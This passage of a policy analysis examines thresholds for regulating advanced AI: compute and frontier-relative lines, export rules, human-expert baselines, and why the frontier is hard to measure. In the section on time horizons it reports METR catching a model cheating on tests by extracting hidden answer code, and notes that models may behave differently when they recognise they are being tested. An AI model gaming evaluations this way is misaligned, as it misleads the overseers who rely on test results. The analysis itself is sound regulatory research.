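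Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90 percent of the training compute in the database, and those in the next factor of ten accounted for 8.6 percent. Earlier years showed a similar pattern, so they assumed it would continue. They also had to guess what share of each year's training compute the largest run would use. Past shares varied a lot, so they drew this figure at random from a range of 5 to 50 percent and ran the projection 1,000 times to get a spread of outcomes.

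The table gives the median forecast, with the 90 percent interval in brackets. The first two columns of results count all models released by the end of the year. The last column counts only models released during the year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
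| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A regulator using the EU's fixed threshold would therefore have a growing total of models to oversee, while one using the relative line would have about 15 new ones a year. Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference, because 165 is a running total. The medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, still about three times as many as the relative line would cover. A narrower relative line, within about a factor of three of the largest run, would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and a wider one, within about a factor of 30, would cover 20 to 24.

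Kumar and Manning checked the method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell within their 90 percent intervals. This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the test years were among those used to fit the model, and four of the 24 counts were zeros that the model was almost certain to get right. Some observed counts were also far from the median estimate. In 2021, for instance, 19 models came within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the median estimate was 9.

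The relative count stays steady largely because of how it is calculated. Suppose the largest run takes a tenth of the year's training compute, models within a factor of ten of it take 90 percent, and these models average half its size. There will then be 18 such models, whether the world's total is 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP. Kumar and Manning made the same assumptions about these shares for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their method gives a similar count each year. Past data offer some independent support, since the observed counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, with no clear trend as training runs grew. But these counts varied almost threefold, and Kumar and Manning's model gave 31 for 2024, because the largest run that year took an unusually small share of the total. A regulator should probably plan for between 6 and 35 models a year, the full range of the intervals.

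Counts after 2023 allow a small further test of the method. It gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, although Kumar and Manning had used the actual size of that year's largest model. By mid-April 2025 the count had reached about 30, with 2 above 10^26. At that rate, it would reach about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast. Later counts are harder to compare because few developers disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 is close to the 24 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2026.

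These counts do not translate directly into the EU's workload. Developers will never sell some of these models there, and the Act may not apply to systems that only generate images or video. But companies that modify another developer's model may also have duties under the Act. The database misses some less prominent models, so the true counts are probably higher, especially well below the frontier. Still, a median of about 15 a year fits Erben and colleagues' advice to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

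### Export rules tied to what rivals can already get

The United States briefly had a rule that was partly frontier-relative, though it was based on the best model that anyone could download instead of the best model overall. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in the Biden administration's last week, controlled exports of AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With exceptions for certain allied countries, a company needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless it had published them.

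The rule also exempted closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights are public. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would compare their capabilities using a range of common benchmarks. The resulting line was again an amount of compute, set at what it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. If that was 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence.

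The exemption was based on the argument that a hostile government has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. In January 2025 officials knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so coverage probably depended only on the fixed threshold at first. The relative part would have begun to matter once open models improved.

The rule would also have let any developer in the world shift the threshold for an American export control. If a Chinese company had published a very capable model, every weaker American model would have become free to export, without anyone in Washington deciding whether that was wise. That is reasonable if the only worry is theft. The same argument is harder to make for a law about accidents or misuse, because a closed model that helps its own customers build weapons remains harmful however many better models people can download.

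The rule was never tested in practice. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists it as defunct.

Officials and politicians have argued over the same idea for chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, on a "sliding scale". He wanted as large a lead as possible instead, and the chip controls that followed in October set fixed limits on performance. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, proposed returning to a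 moving limit, which he called a rolling technical threshold. It would let American companies sell chips to China that were at most slightly better than the best Chinese firms could mass-produce, and the limit would rise as those firms improved.

Supporters of a rolling limit can argue that it gives up little, since China could soon make similar chips anyway. Sullivan would presumably answer that the limit helps China most when China is already catching up. The two sides disagree about whether the United States cares more about the gap between the two countries or about what China can do with a given chip. Legislators writing a law on AI models face much the same choice.

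### Rules set by the best performers

For decades, governments have based rules on the best performers, though usually to make the others improve. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, covers products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials find the most efficient product on the market in each class, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target that manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet. The target applies to the average of all the units a manufacturer sells in that class, so it can still sell some inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones.

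The US Clean Air Act uses a similar method for toxic air pollutants. Section 112 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for existing plants in an industry that are at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants for which it has data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants generally have up to three years to comply, and the EPA must review its standards at least every eight years.

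Under both rules, officials take a measurement, set a target and leave it alone for years, so the target doesn't change from day to day with the best performer. Averaging over the best 12 percent also limits the influence of any single plant, which may have unusual equipment or faulty data. An AI regulator could copy both features by averaging the five largest training runs and fixing the result for a set period.

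The comparison fails on one important point, because Top Runner eventually sets a stricter target for every other Japanese manufacturer when one builds a better refrigerator, whereas a frontier-relative threshold releases some less advanced AI models when a developer trains a better one. A closer equivalent of Top Runner would require every large AI developer to match the safeguards of the most careful ones. That rule would govern how companies behave, so legislators would still need a threshold to decide which companies must follow it.

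### A rival's progress does not make a model safer

The main weakness of this approach is that it stops regulating models once they fall far enough behind the leader. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It can still do this after a competitor releases a more capable model the next month, but a law that covers only the most advanced models will eventually stop covering it, perhaps while millions of people still use it.

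The problem also affects future models. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law covers anything above a tenth of the largest run. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the line will be at about 10^27 FLOP after two years. A company could then train a model on 9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any model had used when the law took effect, and owe no duties under it. Better methods would probably also make the new model considerably more capable than the best model from two years earlier. So a company that always stayed just below the line could go from modest systems to very dangerous ones without coming under the law.

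Defenders of the relative line can answer that a model's danger depends partly on what else is available. If criminals can already use a more capable model without restrictions, a weaker one adds little to what they can do. The people protecting computer networks may also have better tools by then. This argument holds in some cases, depending on who can use the newer model and how well its developer has guarded it. If the leading model is open only to vetted customers and the older one is free to download, criminals will use the older one.

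AI companies have built similar reasoning into their own safety commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and check that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions address the obvious weakness in the argument, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

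Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It changed the policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A pause by one company may well achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But a model that needs better safeguards needs them just as much when a competitor is close behind, and perhaps more, because a close race leaves less time for testing.

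If several companies adopt such policies, each can point to another as its reason for doing less. A law can prevent this by binding all of them at once. A frontier-relative threshold would again make a company's obligations depend partly on its competitors, and without OpenAI's conditions, since the law would stop covering a model merely because others had moved ahead.

### A fixed floor beneath the relative line

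Under a purely relative line, a model can drop out of coverage by falling behind the frontier. The natural fix is to add a fixed floor, so that the law covers any model that is close to the frontier or above a fixed level. South Korea's decree lacks this protection because it joins its conditions with "and" rather than "or".

However, a floor in training compute soon makes the relative line irrelevant. In the earlier example, the relative line starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose legislators add a floor of 10^26, above which the law covers every model. Growing 4.5-fold a year, the relative line passes the floor in under six months. From then on, any model above the relative line is also above the floor, so the floor alone determines what the law covers. It then works as a fixed compute line, with a growing number of models above it.

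Lawmakers could address this in at least two ways. They could impose heavy duties, such as outside testing before release, only on models near the frontier, and light ones, such as reporting serious incidents, on every model above the floor. The regulator would receive more reports each year but would not have to examine every model in depth. Lawmakers could also define the floor by dangerous capabilities instead of compute. If tests showed that a model could break into well-defended networks, for example, the law would keep covering it until the regulator found good reason to exempt it.

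The Clean Air Act has something like a capability floor. Within eight years of setting a standard based on an industry's best performers, the EPA must examine the risk that remains. For pollutants that may cause cancer, it must consider further limits if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. Congress evidently did not assume that matching the best performers would reduce the risk enough.

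An AI regulator has no agreed measure of risk comparable to a cancer rate, so a capability floor would need tests and a standard for judging the results. It would also miss a dangerous model that nobody had tested properly. But it answers the objection better than a compute floor does, because the duties last as long as the model can do what worried legislators. Light duties above a fixed amount of compute could cover some of the models that the tests miss.

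### How often the reference would move

Even with a floor, the relative part of the rule needs a reference, and the leading model changes often. On Epoch AI's index of capability, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader might change one to four times before a developer finished one large training run. These figures cannot include models that developers kept secret.

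A new leading model may move the line only a little, since it may be only slightly better than the old one. But if the law followed every change of leader, providers and officials would have to check every few weeks whether the rule still covered some older model. Kumar and Manning describe a simple way to avoid this. The regulator would record the largest training run at the start of each quarter, and the rule would cover any model trained that quarter whose run was at least a tenth as large. With 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest run would be about 1.5 times bigger by the end of the quarter, or 2.1 times bigger if the regulator waited six months to update the figure. The line would then be slightly too low and would cover a few extra models, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

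The regulator would still have to choose between compute and capability, because the model with the most compute may not be the most capable. For example, GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute than GPT-5, which is more capable. Compute is the more practical measure in one respect, because a developer can compare its planned compute with the published reference before starting the run.

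## The case for defining the line relative to human experts

A regulator that measures the frontier by capability has to keep replacing its tests as models outgrow them, but people's abilities change much more slowly. A law that covers any model able to do the work of a specialist virologist will mean roughly the same thing in ten years, whatever tests and training methods developers use by then.

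A comparison with human experts also bears directly on harm, because few people know how to make a dangerous virus and their scarcity protects everyone else. A model that supplies the missing skill removes this protection, regardless of how little compute was used to train it or how many rivals have since surpassed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, makes a similar case for capability thresholds in general. It adds that capabilities are easier to measure than risk, though they don't account for how people will use a system after its release.

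AI laws have so far relied mainly on compute, so the most detailed human-baseline thresholds are in companies' voluntary safety frameworks.

### Matching experts, helping novices and speeding up research

A model can cross a human-baseline threshold by doing what experts do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, sets such a threshold for inventing new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

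A model can be dangerous well before it matches human experts if it brings a beginner close to an expert's ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that give novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

Developers also compare the speed of research with and without AI. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automated research was plausibly a substantial cause, and progress looked likely to accelerate further. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would otherwise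 expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it may seem, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold improvement in methods, for a combined 9-fold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Readers of an earlier version thought the company might have meant doubling its researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the test in April to rule that out. Doubling productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since researchers may still have to wait for chips.

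OpenAI uses a larger factor. A model meets one of its tests for the "Critical" level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A company progressing three times as fast as before could therefore cross Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording may change, because it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

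These comparisons can give different results for the same model. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not dramatically sped up their progress. A legislator worried about malicious amateurs should therefore not wait for a model to match experts. But a test based on novices could miss a specialised model that helps only people who already know the field.

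Acceleration is probably the hardest of the three for an outsider to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and acknowledged that its review drew partly on unpublished results from the company's own monitoring. Anthropic also wrote that February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

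### Measuring what people can do

A human baseline requires recruiting people and testing them. METR has done this on a fairly large scale for software tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses METR's data, counts 563 attempts by 140 skilled people, who worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used part of the same collection, describes the participants as professionals with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. Staff recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and the researchers discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. About 460 attempts yielded 286 successes.

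METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the human time for each task. If two people succeed, in 4 and 9 hours, the human time is 6 hours. Failed attempts don't count, so the human time for a hard task can be shorter than most professionals would need. If nobody succeeded, the human time is an estimate, usually from the person who created the task.

This method cannot cover some of the comparisons that matter most. Nobody could assemble a large sample of the world's few hundred leading specialists in a dangerous field, and it would be reckless to ask them to design a new weapon in a timed test. A regulator would have to ask a few of them to judge the model's work instead, which would give an informed opinion but not a measured baseline.

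Even for ordinary tasks, "as good as an expert" is vague unless it specifies which experts, with what tools and for how long. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would require developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers would also have to report any differences between the human and model tests. Those without a human baseline would have to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

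*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard and found noticeable differences. A law with a human-baseline threshold should probably require these disclosures. Otherwise a developer could keep its model below the line by comparing it with unusually good experts.

### A line at 16 hours

METR combines its human times with the results of AI models to calculate a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. It fits a curve that can be written as:

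P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50 percent. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success has only a 4-hour horizon at 80 percent. A statute would therefore have to specify the success rate as well as the hours.

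Suppose a law covered every model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

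| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | Position relative to a 16-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Choosing one scoring rule in advance would not have settled the matter either, because the intervals for the first two estimates both include 16 hours.

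Each rule would also cause a problem in a law. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon, so cheating could help its developer escape the law. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for engineering it did not do, although a legislator worried about hacking might well want to know that it could get at hidden files. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for a 16-hour line. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so an apparently minor edit to the test could change a developer's legal duties. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

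The human times are also uncertain. METR has measured human times for few of its long tasks, so a line at 16 hours would rest largely on estimates. The longest task in the public part of the collection takes people about seven and a half hours. Since METR publishes a single time for each task, *Think Fast* assumes that the true time could be 0.7 to 1.5 times the published one. On that assumption, a task listed at 16 hours might take between 11 and 24 hours.

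These problems matter less when a model is far from the line. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. The range is wide but far below 16 hours, so METR could use it as evidence that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also considered the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, and could still conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research.

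So a time horizon can help an expert who is weighing several kinds of evidence, but for now it is a poor trigger for legal duties by itself. Legislators who want to use it that way could cover any model whose interval reaches the line. That rule would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol even under METR's standard method, and it would give developers a reason to pay for better measurement.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

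In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 adults in the Boston area by advertising at universities, on social media and at community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

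The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

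The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. But the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly hinder people or help them considerably.

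The trial was too small to support further conclusions because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

If a law covered models that at least double a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have shown whether mid-2025 models crossed the line. By a standard formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That is more than three times as many people as took part.

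Computer-based tests gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17 percent of the questions and coding problems correctly, compared with about 5 percent for those with only the internet. The same law might therefore cover a model if it is judged by a computer-based test but not if it is judged by a laboratory trial.

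Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests miss manual skills and that beginners often cannot tell when an AI model is wrong. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The laboratory evidence should count for more in a law about weapons, because an attacker has to make something physical.

But laboratory trials are slow. Two new models came out while this trial was under way, and the results appeared almost six months after the last session. The laboratory work alone lasted longer than the median leading model stays in the lead. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. A regulator could realistically run a large trial every year or two and use it to work out how scores on cheaper computer tests relate to performance in the laboratory.

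### When the comparison group already uses AI

The researchers in this trial blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. This kind of comparison will become harder to arrange, and less like ordinary life, as companies build AI into more search engines and laboratory software.

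Letting the comparison group use whatever tools people normally use, as a regulator might prefer, can cause baseline drift. If those tools already include AI, each new model will appear to add little, even as the total help people get from AI keeps growing.

Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous procedure without AI, and each new model makes success 1.4 times as likely as the one before. The law covers any model that at least doubles the success rate. If the regulator compares each new model with its predecessor, none will cross the line. After five models, about 27 percent of novices can complete the procedure, more than five times as many as without AI.

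Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". In this example, the choice of base case determines whether the law ever applies. A drifting baseline also works much like a competitor-dependent commitment, because a developer's duties shrink when someone else releases a more capable model.

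Acceleration tests can drift too. Suppose a chip shortage cuts the yearly gain researchers could make without AI from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools bring it back up to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what people could do alone, since two years of 3-fold gains multiply to 9-fold. But overall progress is no faster than it was before the shortage.

Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 to say that such a case would not cross its threshold. It reasoned that a steady trend might well simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. That choice is sensible for this purpose, but a law meant to detect when a company depends on AI for much of its research would need a different test.

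### Freezing the baseline at a date

The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with the same past conditions. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for novices and the 2024 rate of progress as its baseline for research. Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the invented example, a fixed baseline would put the third model above the line, because it makes success about 2.7 times as likely as it was without AI.

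A frozen baseline is fairly practical for research speed, since a company can look up how long a given improvement took in 2024. It is harder to keep a fixed baseline for human performance, because people change. A student recruited in 2030 may have used AI throughout school, and may do worse without it than a student in 2021 would have done. The trial would then exaggerate how much the model helps. If the student has learned more biology thanks to AI, the trial would understate it. The internet has changed as well, and a search today may turn up instructions written with AI. Even the internet group in Hong and colleagues' trial had the websites of 2025, not those of 2021.

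A regulator could avoid some of this by testing a large comparison group once and keeping the results, along with copies of the websites and software that participants used. Later trials would mostly need people who use the new model. But the later participants might be more skilled or motivated than the original group, or have better equipment, and random assignment could no longer even out the differences. A small new comparison group in each trial would help show whether the old results still hold. The regulator would also have to start soon, while it can still find enough people who learned to work without AI.

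A frozen baseline also makes the law cover more models every year. Once cheap, widely available models double a novice's success compared with 2021, almost every new general-purpose model will do so too, including many that give an attacker nothing new. Covering them all is safer than letting a dangerous model drop out because better ones exist, but the regulator could not examine every one closely. It could use the frozen baseline to decide which models the law covers, and a comparison with current tools to decide which to examine first.

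## Can regulators tell where the frontier is?

A human baseline lets a regulator judge a model without comparing it to other models. Most other moving thresholds depend on knowing how far the leading developers have got, and developers keep much of that secret. A regulator that wants to raise a compute threshold needs some idea of how large current training runs are, and a frontier-relative threshold can't be calculated until somebody has measured the frontier.

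### Training compute that nobody publishes

According to Erben and colleagues, developers rarely report training compute, and those that do seldom explain how they calculated it. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed flagship models of 2026.

The press has published some of the ingredients for one. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on about 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. An outsider can turn such figures into an estimate with a simple formula:

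C = N × H × L × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, H is each chip's top speed, L is the run's length in seconds, and U is the share of top speed that the run achieves.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs close to 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP for 90 days at 20 percent of full speed, and 6.2 × 10^26 for 120 days at 60 percent. But OpenAI may have used newer chips that are at least twice as fast, and training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the speed again. Together, these would raise the upper figure to about 2.5 × 10^27. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 16, which equals almost two years of growth in the largest training runs.

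The other usual method requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which outsiders know even less about. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison of September's leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, could only put their size at hundreds or even tens of billions of parameters.

Even a candid developer might not have a single compute figure to report. Suppose it combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one system. Adding up the compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest component gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend the second rule for practical reasons, but they concede that a developer could use it to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

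### Models that outsiders cannot test

On 8 September 2026, days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Willison (2026) quotes the company as describing a "step change in performance of our internal model". The system found the proof in about 88 hours, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. So OpenAI apparently already had a model stronger, at least in mathematics, than the one it had just begun to sell.

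A month later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and had set no release date for it. Nobody had independently verified the claims at that point. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

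Even with those corrections, the manuscripts are fairly good evidence of a large advance in mathematics, but they provide almost no evidence about training compute. OpenAI disclosed that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but this figure covers running the model, not training it.

OpenAI had also reported results from unreleased models earlier in the year. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes its February attempt at ten research-level problems with an internal model. In May it published a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The disproof came out of tests of an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Other companies may have had equally strong models that they never mentioned.

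It isn't always clear what counts as a release, either. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and the government approved access customer by customer. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, but sells the same underlying model to the public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2 (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026)). A law that measures the frontier by released models has to specify whether a model with fifty approved customers counts. If it also leaves out models still in research, as the AI Act's definition probably does, the official frontier may be well behind the most capable models that exist.

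Governments may know more than the public about where the frontier is. The US government told CAISI, its AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to thezvi's *AI #172*. Officials with access to such results could set the threshold more accurately, but the companies it binds could not check the officials' work.

### Two scores on the same day

Even when a model is public, the regulator must still decide how to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI model must work out the rules by playing. On one day in September, the organisation behind the test published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

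ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The lower score came from a standard set-up used for every company's models, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a set-up with features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With them, and with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, far more than in the standard set-up at maximum effort.

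The most widely circulated comparison put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web notes that the two figures came from different set-ups and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), how much the set-up could change Sol's results.

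If a law covered any model that scores at least two-thirds as much as the best one, the threshold would be 41.8 percent with the standard set-up and 66.6 percent with the other. If a regulator took the highest published score as its reference but tested every model in the standard set-up, even Astra would fall below the threshold, because it scores 62.7 percent in that set-up.

ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups answer different questions and plans to report results from both. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, so it suits a frontier-relative threshold. A regulator worried about a particular danger should use whichever set-up gets the best performance from the model, since an attacker would do the same. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol also varied with a choice the tester made.

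Which model appears to lead also depends on the test. Journal du Net found few tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run under identical conditions. Among the roughly comparable ones, OpenAI's Astra led by 12 points on a test of scientific work, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led by about 8 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. In November OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. But the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

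Such disputes matter less if the line is set well below the frontier. A regulator that wants to cover the leading dozen models doesn't need to know which one is first, and the answer would change within weeks.

### What a company gains by keeping quiet

A frontier-relative threshold gives companies a reason to care what others believe about the frontier. Suppose the line is a tenth of the largest known training run, which used 10^26 FLOP, so the line is at 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that one company has secretly completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, and its rival sells a model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

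| What the company reports | Largest known run | Line | Rival's model at 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the new run | 10^26 | 10^25 | Covered |
| The true figure, 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Not covered |
| An inflated figure, 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^27 | Not covered |

If the company doesn't disclose the size of its large run, its rival stays subject to the law. The company loses little by staying silent, because its own model is above the threshold either way. If the law requires only a notice that a model exceeds the threshold, the company can comply fully without revealing by how much. But it might have a reason to disclose the large run if it also sells a smaller model at 5 × 10^25, because disclosure would exempt that model as well as its rival's.

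If a company stays silent, the law covers more models than intended, which errs on the side of caution. An inflated claim is more dangerous because it exempts models that the law should cover. The company that makes the claim still has duties for the model it describes, but every model between 10^25 and 10^27 becomes exempt. A foreign company that sells nothing in the country would not have even those duties, but its claim could still raise the threshold for everyone else.

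The regulator can reduce both problems by using the median of the five largest verified runs instead of the largest known one. If all five used 10^26 FLOP and one company then reports 10^27, the median doesn't move. It rises only once three of the five runs are larger, so a single company gains nothing by hiding or exaggerating a run. However, the line then lags somewhat behind the true frontier.

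A law could also require confidential reports of the exact figures, with penalties for overstating compute as well as understating it. Confidentiality would be imperfect if the line depended on one run. If the line were set at a tenth of that run's compute, for example, competitors could infer from a published line of 10^26 operations that somebody had trained a model on 10^27. Using a median would also avoid most of this disclosure.

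### How a capability measure changes the incentives

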